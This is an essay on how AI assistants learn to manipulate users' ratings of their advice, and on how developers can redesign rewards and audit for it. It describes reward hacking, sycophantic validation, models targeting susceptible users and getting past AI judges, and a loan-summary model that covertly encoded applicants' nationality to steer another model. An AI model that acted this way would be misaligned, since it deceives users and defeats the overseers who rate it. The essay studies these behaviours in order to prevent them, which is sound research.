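A lie that reliably does good will pass a test based on average outcomes. Suppose the assistant stops her from buying the second course by telling her, falsely, that the police are investigating the provider. She is €600 better off on average. But the assistant could probably have stopped her by telling her that the employer had turned down similar certificates, and she could have used that fact again when considering the next course. The lie leaves her with a false belief about the provider, which she may pass on to friends.

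The case is harder if she would have ignored the truth. A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, may say that the assistant should then lie. But one result of such lies is that customers who learn about them can no longer rely on the assistant when it tells the truth. The assistant would also have to judge correctly what is good for her, and the model trained by Williams and colleagues presented harmful advice as good for the user.

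Many people would object even if the assistant judged correctly, because it is her money and she is entitled to decide with true information. For the same reason, a higher return rate in the colonoscopy trial could not replace the patients' consent. In an emergency, such as when someone is about to jump from a bridge, a false reassurance may be justified, but it is still manipulation, and whoever used it owes the person an explanation later.

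People also disagree about which results are good. A Clinton voter and a Trump voter would probably disagree about a method that kept Clinton voters from protesting. Even willingness to repair a relationship isn't always desirable. An assistant that persuaded someone to apologise to a violent partner would do well on that measure but could put the person in danger. The fifth test therefore uses the person's own goals, which the assessor should take from before the influence began. Otherwise the assessor could count the second course as a success because it meets a goal that came from message C.

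Bad results don't prove manipulation either. After message A, the woman might enter for the exam because four modules already count towards it, and then fail. The assistant would have told her something true and relevant, and she would have taken a reasonable risk.

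## Training an assistant so that changing the user's judgement does not pay

The five tests apply to a change in the woman's view after it has happened. A developer can act earlier, by asking whether the assistant would have sent her the same message if her later rating had not counted in training. If it wouldn't have, the assistant has learned that changing her judgement raises its rating. A message it would have sent anyway may still be false or unkind, but not because of the rating.

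*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar question. Suppose the assistant could directly set her opinion of the course and nothing else. If doing so would change its reward, the assistant has an *instrumental control incentive* over her opinion, which means that controlling her opinion is a way to get reward. An assistant trained on her rating form has this incentive.

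Researchers can test a finished model for reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes changing what a model believes its grader rewards and watching whether its behaviour changes. In one example, the model learns that the grader likes one way of writing a loop in a program while the user prefers another. If the model switches to the grader's way, it can't be doing so to please the user.

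An assistant could pass such a check even if ratings had shaped its behaviour. If training has made message C a habit, the assistant may send it even to customers who will never see a form. So the developer also has to ask whether training would have made message C more common if later ratings had not counted. The answer depends on the design of the reward.

Training can overcorrect. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) studied models that give in to a confident user even though their beliefs haven't changed. Training a model only to resist such pressure worked, but the model then almost stopped responding to good evidence. Similarly, an assistant trained only to leave customers' opinions alone might not mention the four modules.

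### Leaving out ratings given after a talk about the outcome

The simplest change is to drop any rating that a customer gives after discussing the outcome with the assistant. The assistant then gets no reward for sending message A, B or C, because the customer's rating no longer counts once she has received one of them.

Dropping the ratings of customers who come back to talk makes the advice look better than it is, because unhappy customers are the most likely to come back. Suppose the advice works out for 70 customers out of 100, who would each rate it 4, and fails for the other 30, who would each rate it 2. The average is 3.4. If 20 of the unhappy customers return to complain and the developer drops their ratings, the average rises to 3.75. The assistant also gains by drawing dissatisfied customers into conversation, since their low ratings are then dropped.

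The company can avoid this by asking for her rating when she returns, before the assistant replies. She won't have heard about the modules by then, but the company could print such facts on the form, as long as someone other than the assistant chooses them. However, the assistant could still reframe a bad outcome in advance, no matter when the company asks for the rating.

### Having an informed third party give the score

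A reviewer who has the original conversation, the employer's refusal and the exam board's rules could score the advice instead. If the reviewer estimates the user's informed rating correctly, the score is 2.5 whatever the assistant tells her afterwards, so messages B and C don't raise it. Message A doesn't raise it either, because the reviewer already knows about the modules. A developer who wants the assistant to pass on useful facts must have the reviewer score that separately.

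Paid annotators are also harder to manipulate than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It can't pick out gullible annotators the way it picked out gullible simulated users.

However, a reviewer who can see how the user reacted may reward the assistant for saying what the user wanted to hear. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small language model to comfort simulated users and rewarded it according to their emotional reactions. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then gave the model posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be at fault. Each time the share of users seeking validation in training rose by 10 percentage points, the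 share of posters the model cleared of blame rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

In one variation, a separate model scored each conversation as a whole. It had no access to the users' secret wishes or emotion scores, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Making half the users validation-seekers still raised the share of at-fault people the model cleared by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The scorer had read the users' replies, and its scores correlated closely with their reactions (0.76), so it probably inferred what they wanted from how pleased they sounded. A reviewer of the bookkeeping advice should therefore read what the woman asked for and what the assistant wrote, but not her thanks.

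Training can also keep the user's rating and subtract a penalty. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. This penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A penalty on reframing would require a way to distinguish message A from message C, which is harder. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties on clearing people of blame, but the results varied between training runs, sometimes in opposite directions.

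Third-party review is slow and expensive, and it requires a stranger or another model to read customers' conversations. The reviewer may also apply their own standard instead of estimating the woman's informed rating, for example if they think €1,800 is an absurd price for any course.

### Separating the assistant that consoles from the one that is rated

A company could also use two systems, one that advises customers and has its advice rated, and another that talks to them when something has gone wrong. If the developer never trains the second system on ratings of the first, consoling customers can't raise the second system's score.

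A loan experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two can still end up working together. A language model rewrote loan applications as summaries that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applications using only those summaries. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the decisions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers scored each summary on its own, with no credit for the later decision, the model stopped doing this.

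The steering came back when the researchers scored the first model's summaries by passing them to a separate, frozen model and checking how the frozen model's decisions turned out. The frozen model wasn't learning, but the first model learned to write summaries that steered it.

The rated adviser could do the same with a handover note. If it writes "customer mainly interested in learning", the consoling system may repeat this in good faith, and the woman receives message C even though the system sending it has nothing to gain. The consoling system should therefore read the original conversation instead of the adviser's note. The adviser's reward should also exclude ratings given after the second conversation.

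Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude in *MONA* that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to an overseer beforehand, not on its consequences. Applied strictly, that would rule out hindsight feedback, which made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots far more useful. The *MONA* researchers don't recommend their method for today's systems, and they say it can't prevent flattery within a single reply. For an advice service, it seems reasonable to count the facts of the outcome, such as whether the employer accepted the certificate, but not the customer's opinion of those facts after an assistant has influenced it.

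### Ignoring reward that comes through a change in the user

A message can raise a rating by several routes, such as helping the woman get something she wants or changing what she wants. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose counting only the reward that arrives by acceptable routes.

They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. People's political beliefs are one example. The training then scores an action *a* as follows, where *Z* is the delicate part, *ā* is a default action such as staying silent, and *U* is the total reward:

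score of *a* = *U*(take action *a*, but set *Z* to what it would have been after *ā*)

In their example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the training scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

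The woman's ratings from the earlier example show how much depends on what the designers protect. The table gives each message's gain over silence.

| What counts as delicate | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Her standards and mood | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Her standards, mood and beliefs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is the most attractive. Message A keeps its half point because it tells her something relevant to an exam she already wanted to pass. But if beliefs aren't treated as delicate, a lie such as "the employer will accept the certificate from next year" would also raise the score, so the developer still has to check messages for accuracy. Treating beliefs as delicate too removes the reward for lying, but also the reward for informing her. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated.

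A system can still influence users after the incentive to do so is removed. In their simulation of a system that recommends articles, users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raised the related problem that side effects can be systematic when the thing being influenced is closely linked to the reward. For example, an assistant that learned a cheerful tone because customers enjoy it while shopping may send message B out of habit.

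The score also depends on how she would have rated the advice if her standards had developed without the message, which nobody observes. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure such effects without further assumptions. A rough substitute is to have the form ask her to judge by her earlier standard: "In March you wanted a certificate this employer would accept. By that measure, how good was the advice?" This works if people's standards change little between the advice and the form. It ignores any change of mind a customer has had for good reasons of her own.

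### Four more objectives, and unambiguous desirability

Carroll and colleagues compare several other ways of scoring an agent when a user's standards can change. In the table, θ is again the user's cognitive state, and R is the score for one step.

| Objective | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R under the θ the user would probably have had at each step if the agent had done nothing |
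| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R under the user's actual θ at each step, using only policies that leave θ to develop as it would have anyway |
| Myopic reward | R for the current step only, under the user's current θ |
| Privileged reward | Σ R under one θ that the designers have chosen as correct |

Natural-shifts reward gives message C no credit for the standard that the message creates. It would take into account a change of mind that the woman was going to have anyway. But people don't always improve when left alone. If she would have gone on blaming herself for years, the agent has to serve the standards of someone who blames herself.

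Constrained real-time reward forbids the agent from changing how those standards develop. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy it allowed was doing nothing.

Myopic reward removes any incentive to prepare a customer for a rating several steps later, but message C still earns reward if the rating form comes next. Myopic reward can even make behaviour worse, because an agent that ignores later effects has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but reduces trust over time.

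The informed rating is a kind of privileged reward. It is a good choice if the designers can estimate it, but they have to decide what "informed" includes and defend that decision to users who disagree.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a condition called *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π, which is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

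EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π as judged by a user in state θ, π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and Θ contains every state the user could reach under some policy. The assistant's policy must score at least as high as π_noop when judged by the user in each state in Θ.

Suppose the woman could hold three standards. The scores are invented, with silence at 0 for each.

| Her standard | Message A | Message C |
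|---|---|---|
| Initial: she bought the course for the certificate | +2 | −5 |
| Informed: the same aim, with all the facts in view | +3 | −6 |
| Reframed: she believes she mainly wanted to learn | +1 | +4 |

Message C scores badly on the first two rows because it is false and may stop her from claiming a refund. Her reframed self likes it, but that approval can't make up for the bad scores, so the message fails. Message A passes. Silence also passes, because it is being compared with itself, so Carroll and colleagues add a tie-breaker called Pareto efficiency. It rejects a policy if another acceptable one is better by some standard and worse by none. Here it selects message A over silence.

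Suppose a different message could have made her so angry that she wanted only an apology and resented any talk of a bright side. She never receives that message, but her angry standard still counts because the assistant could have created it. If message A scores −1 by that standard, it fails as well. The more persuasive an assistant is, the more standards it could create, and the harder it becomes to do anything that satisfies them all.

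### Would these rules also block therapy?

People go to a therapist or coach because they want to change, but when they start they may dislike what the work involves. Diana's AI trainer can't meet the condition if it nudges her to exercise, because when Diana is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. The trainer has to let her stay on the couch, just as Bob's system has to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be the main thing a tutor or therapy chatbot offers.

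The objection is weaker against the designs that only change the reward. Dropping late ratings, using a reviewer and separating the two systems all leave an assistant free to help someone see an event differently. But an assistant that gets no reward for helping people change may never become good at it. A coaching assistant probably needs some reward for change, measured by something other than the client's opinion of the assistant.

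Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that requiring unambiguous desirability makes alignment trivial, because inaction always satisfies the requirement. They would instead limit how far the user's preferences may move from a baseline, both in total and at each step. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For a teaching system, it could be what a human tutor would bring about. Among their other conditions, the system must not increase factual errors that shape what people want, and the user must not end up too dissatisfied with the result.

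The condition on errors excludes message C. The budget is less effective because it measures how much a person has changed, not whether the change was good. It might rule out recovery from a long depression, yet it would allow a small false belief about a bookkeeping course. Dissatisfaction at the end is also weak evidence, since Bob ends up delighted. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the budget should be and how to measure preferences, and they concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's current path includes an addiction.

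*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that an assistant update its model of the user quickly, because tying users to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they grow. But an assistant that updates quickly would also adopt the standard that message C had just given the woman. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) more cautiously argues that developers have to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether to follow it.

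### Letting users authorise a direction of change

A more promising reply is to let users say in advance how they want to change. Rested Diana could tell her trainer, "Nudge me when I'm tired, at most three times a week, until June." The trainer would then have permission to do something that tired Diana dislikes. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express such wishes, because it scores what the agent does and not the change from one state of mind to another. They suggest that scoring those changes too might help capture which influence is legitimate.

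The wording of the woman's request affects what she has authorised. If she says "Help me feel better about the course", message C does what she asked. If she says "Help me stop thinking I'm hopeless with money", she has authorised a change in how she sees herself, but not in her opinion of the assistant's advice. A developer could make it a general rule that permission to reframe never covers the system's own mistakes.

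A user's request may also have little effect on a model whose training encourages the opposite. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added a line such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to posts by people who were at fault. Training on the mixed group of users increased how often the model cleared these people of blame by 11 percentage points with the request and 13 without it. The researchers tested mainly one small model, with simulated users in training and single replies in the test, so other assistants may respond better, but developers can't assume that such a request will protect the user.

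When the model could see users' goals during training, it learned to follow them but did not get better at judging who was in the wrong. It cleared at least 96% of people of blame when the stated goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault people when the goal was something else. A user who authorises comfort from such a model therefore gets it even when they owe someone an apology.

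## Testing an assistant for manipulated ratings

After removing the reward for changing users' judgement, a developer still has to check whether the assistant has stopped doing it. Later ratings alone can't show this, but an auditor can learn more by randomly assigning what customers hear between a bad outcome and the rating form.

### The experiment

The auditor recruits people for whom the assistant's advice has turned out badly and randomly gives each of them one of three follow-ups:

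- No follow-up at all.
- A neutral factual follow-up, which someone other than the assistant writes. In the bookkeeping case, it would quote the woman's original request, state that the employer refused the certificate, and mention the four modules.
- The assistant's own follow-up, whatever it chooses to say.

The auditor does this with two versions of the assistant, which the developer trained in the same way except that only one received reward from later ratings. That makes six groups. An outside auditor who can't get both versions can still measure how the assistant's follow-ups affect people, but can't determine whether it learned to write them from later ratings.

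Researchers have run experiments with most of these parts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a team at Google DeepMind randomly assigned about a third of 10,101 participants to read information cards instead of talking to an AI model. The cards argued for one side, as the model did, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted information. An audit of ratings needs balanced cards, because it tests whether people end up with an accurate judgement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments with versions of a model that showed different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user.

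The neutral follow-up should also be about as friendly as the assistant's. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih had a chatbot help people reinterpret something that had made them angry at work. When people knew they were talking to an AI, adding sympathy for their feelings raised their rating of its success from 3.45 to 3.82 on a seven-point scale. If the neutral follow-up is much colder than the assistant's, the auditor may mistake the effect of ordinary warmth for manipulation.

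The auditor then takes five measurements. First, the participant rates the original advice. Second, she answers a question about a recorded fact, such as why she wanted the course, and the auditor checks her answer against the log. Third, she makes a real choice, for example between several further courses, and the auditor records whether she checks with her employer before choosing. Fourth, the auditor tells her what the follow-up was, why the assistant wrote it and what the log shows, and asks her to rate the advice again. Fifth, and separately, an informed third party estimates her informed rating from the request, the advice and the outcome, without seeing the follow-up.

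Asking her why she wanted the course would remind her of the certificate, so the question has to come after the first rating. The disclosure has to come after the choice.

Participants should agree beforehand to a study in which different people receive different messages, since some of the messages may be manipulative. The auditor should also pay for any losses and finish debriefing participants well before any refund deadline. The DeepMind team limited the stakes by having people commit part of a small bonus to their decisions. Afterwards, the team told participants which parts of the study it had made up and required them to pass a quiz on the explanation.

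### One set of invented results

Suppose the audit produces these averages. Ratings are from 1 to 5.

| Training and follow-up | Later rating | Recalled why they bought the course | Third party's rating | Checked before choosing another course | Rating after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without later ratings: none | 2.0 | 84% | 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Without later ratings: neutral | 2.5 | 88% | 2.5 | 62% | 2.5 |
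| Without later ratings: assistant's own | 2.8 | 87% | 2.5 | 61% | 2.5 |
| With later ratings: none | 2.0 | 85% | 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| With later ratings: neutral | 2.5 | 88% | 2.5 | 61% | 2.5 |
| With later ratings: assistant's own | 3.4 | 62% | 2.5 | 41% | 2.2 |

The neutral follow-up helped. It raised the rating by half a point, to the level the third party thought right, and the rating stayed there after disclosure. People's memory and choices were at least as good as before.

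The assistant trained without later ratings raised the rating to 0.3 above the third party's figure. The extra 0.3 disappeared after disclosure, so people had no lasting reason for it. But they remembered why they had bought the course and were just as likely to check before choosing another. This looks like the effect of a kind tone, which didn't help people judge the advice but, on this evidence, wasn't manipulation either. The company still shouldn't train on the 2.8 rating.

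The worrying results came from the assistant trained on later ratings. Its follow-up produced a rating 0.9 points higher than the neutral follow-up did, while a quarter of the participants forgot why they had bought the course and a fifth stopped checking. After disclosure, the rating fell below the third party's. Annoyance at the assistant probably caused some of that drop, so the auditor shouldn't treat 2.2 as the true value of the advice.

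To estimate how much of the rise comes from training on later ratings, the auditor subtracts the other version's rise:

(3.4 − 2.5) − (2.8 − 2.5) = 0.6

If both versions had raised the rating by 0.9 and damaged recall equally, the follow-up would still be manipulative, but the cause would be something other than training on later ratings, perhaps training on immediate approval. If the version trained on later ratings had scored higher in the groups without a follow-up, it might have given better advice or reframed a bad outcome in advance. A higher rating from the third party would suggest better advice.

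One trained copy of each version may not be enough, since two training runs of the same version can produce different behavior by chance. An auditor with the budget should ask for several copies of each.

### How many people the audit needs

The 0.3-point difference in the table is small enough to appear by luck. For comparing two averages, *Statistical primer* gives the usual formula for the number of people in each group:

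n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.842)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary, and δ is the difference the auditor wants to detect. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 1.1 and δ = 0.3, n is about 211.

The auditor would need at least 211 people per group, and more if the ratings vary as much as Li and Shih's did. They found standard deviations of about 1.8 to 1.9 on a seven-point scale, or roughly 1.2 to 1.3 on a five-point one, which would require about 240 to 280 people per group. Some people will also drop out if the rating comes weeks after the advice. In one experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 86.5% returned after a month. At that rate, the auditor would need to start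 with 244 people per group to finish with 211. If the auditor subtracts one version's rise from the other's, detecting a 0.3-point difference takes twice as many people in each group, because the calculation uses four averages instead of two.

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

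This is a serious problem if the assistant manipulates only a few people. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to manipulate a susceptible 2% of users. Suppose message C raises the ratings of 2% of users by two points each and doesn't affect anyone else. The average rises by only 0.04, so the formula gives about 11,900 people per group, or more than 71,000 for all six. An audit with 211 per group would almost certainly find nothing, and the company might report that its assistant had passed.

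### Looking for a few large changes

An average is a poor measure here because it spreads a large change in a few people over everyone. The auditor can instead ask for ratings before and after the follow-up, and count the people whose rating rises by at least 1.5 points. The auditor could also recruit more of the people the assistant is likely to target. The table uses the formulas for averages and proportions in *Statistical primer*, again with 80% power.

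| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| Average rating, 2% of participants susceptible | 11,900 |
| Average rating, 20% of participants susceptible | 119 |
| Share with a large rise: 3% against 1% by chance | 770 |
| Share with a large rise: 7% against 5% by chance | 2,200 |

Counting large rises works best when they seldom happen by chance. Asking twice has a drawback, because someone who has just given the advice a 2 may repeat that rating to be consistent. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a large rise before seeing the data. Otherwise, the auditor could pick the cut-off that gives the most striking result.

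A rank test avoids choosing a cut-off. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes one that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed for treatments with rare but dramatic effects. The analyst takes every possible set of, say, ten participants and notes who in each set had the largest rise in ratings. If half the participants received the assistant's follow-up and it made no difference, someone from that half should have the largest rise in about half the sets. If the follow-up raised a few people's ratings a lot, someone from that half will have the largest rise more often. Larger sets give more weight to the biggest changes.

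Medical researchers face the same difficulty with drugs that work for only some patients. *Adaptive multicenter designs for continuous response clinical trials* (2018) tests for the existence of a group of responders instead of an improvement in the average patient. The researchers specify in advance which combinations of group size and effect size would matter, then recruit enough people to detect them. An auditor could likewise decide that a two-point shift among 2% of users is unacceptable and plan a test large enough to detect it.

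To recruit susceptible people, an auditor needs some idea of who they are. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, signs of actual harm were more common when users were vulnerable, relied heavily on the assistant, were attached to it or treated it as an authority, with the strongest association for the last two. These users could also be harmed most by a manipulative follow-up, so an auditor should hesitate to expose them to one.

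A safer first step is to use test accounts. The auditor sends the assistant the same complaint many times and changes only the customer's background. One customer mentions that she usually checks things with her accountant, while another writes that she would be lost without the assistant. If only the second receives message C, the auditor has found targeting without manipulating a real customer. The test can't show whether the message would work, and it misses targeting based on cues the auditor didn't think of.

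### Who notices the problem

Someone also has to read the messages, and ordinary users may not be the right people to do it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the nearly 9,000 replies for three kinds of behaviour.

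Soothing means comforting and calming people or affirming their worth. Reframing includes offering another interpretation, explaining a reaction, and disagreeing with where someone has put the blame. Endorsing means agreeing with a person's account of causes or blame, or intensifying the emotion. Soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a reply could soothe a great deal whether or not it endorsed anything.

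| Change from the model's default replies, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the model more soothing, but they moved reframing and endorsing in opposite directions. The extra endorsing in the friend's replies was mostly calm agreement, with no reliable increase in emotional language. This may be why it is easy to miss.

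Chi and colleagues then showed replies to 94 American adults and asked them to look for the same behaviours. Two annotators with clinical training had separately scored 60 of the replies. Both annotators found endorsing in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of those (60%). With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 42% to 75%. The lay raters seldom saw endorsing where there was none. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

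These people had a list of what to look for and no stake in the conversation. Someone reading a reply about her own €1,800 without a list would probably notice less, though the study didn't test that.

Endorsing a user's view could easily raise a later rating. If the woman writes that her employer is just being fussy, an assistant that replies "They clearly are" pleases her and draws attention away from its own advice. But agreement isn't always a fault, because the employer may really be fussy. More reframing isn't always good either. The scoring guide gives credit for a new interpretation whether or not it is true, so message C might score well. An auditor who borrows the guide should also check the interpretation against the log.

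### Using AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's replies. It can read far more conversations than any team of clinicians, which helps when only a few contain a problem. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the two clinically trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsing (0.40 out of 1). The AI judges agreed more closely with the average of the annotators' ratings (0.63 and 0.65). That doesn't make them better than the annotators, because averaging smooths out each person's quirks.

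Other judges have been too lenient. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early test in which a judge gave a mental-health chatbot the top grade in 88% of its ratings, while clinicians did so in 46% of theirs. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, and the judge never did. A judge this lenient could miss the rare, serious cases that an audit is meant to find.

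A judge can agree closely with human ratings and still miss severe cases. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their judge's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a sample with hardly any severe cases, a judge that always answered "mild" would do as well. An auditor should therefore ask what share of the severe cases a judge finds. Cases can also be lost before the judge rates them. The cheaper model that Sharma and colleagues used to screen conversations discarded just over 10% of the relevant ones.

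False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 2% of follow-ups are manipulative, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 11.6% of all follow-ups, and fewer than one in six of those would be manipulative. Before anyone reports a rate of manipulation, people have to read the flagged follow-ups and a random sample of the rest to see what the judge missed.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reviews research suggesting that judges may also favour long replies, replies in a certain position, or their own writing, although one study there found no preference for length. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the researchers took sensible precautions by choosing judges that hadn't written the replies, asking one yes-or-no question at a time, and running each judge 25 times.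 Models from different companies may still share blind spots.

What the judge is asked matters as much as which judge is used. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to score replies for general quality, on 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over users' judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not increase this behaviour, but it did not reduce it much either. A judge that scores overall quality may likewise fail to mark down message C. It is better to give the judge the log and ask, "Does this follow-up say the customer wanted something that her original request contradicts?" The judges in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had to cite the messages behind each score, which lets a person check the answer quickly.

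An auditor can't settle some questions from the log, such as whether a consoling remark went too far. The ten clinicians who helped calibrate *SAFE-Teen* found that even clinical safety can be quite subjective. The auditor should report disagreements on such questions instead of hiding them in an average.

The developer should also keep the audit's judge out of training. If an assistant has learned to get past a judge, as the booking model trained by Williams and colleagues did, it will also pass an audit that relies on the same judge.

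Even a perfect judge couldn't replace the experiment, because manipulative wording doesn't reliably predict an effect. In the political part of the DeepMind study, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only a hidden goal, yet the two versions changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because people noticed them. The effects also differed between finance, health and politics, and between India and the two Western countries. An assistant that passes an audit on bookkeeping courses in one country may therefore need another audit before it advises people elsewhere about their health.
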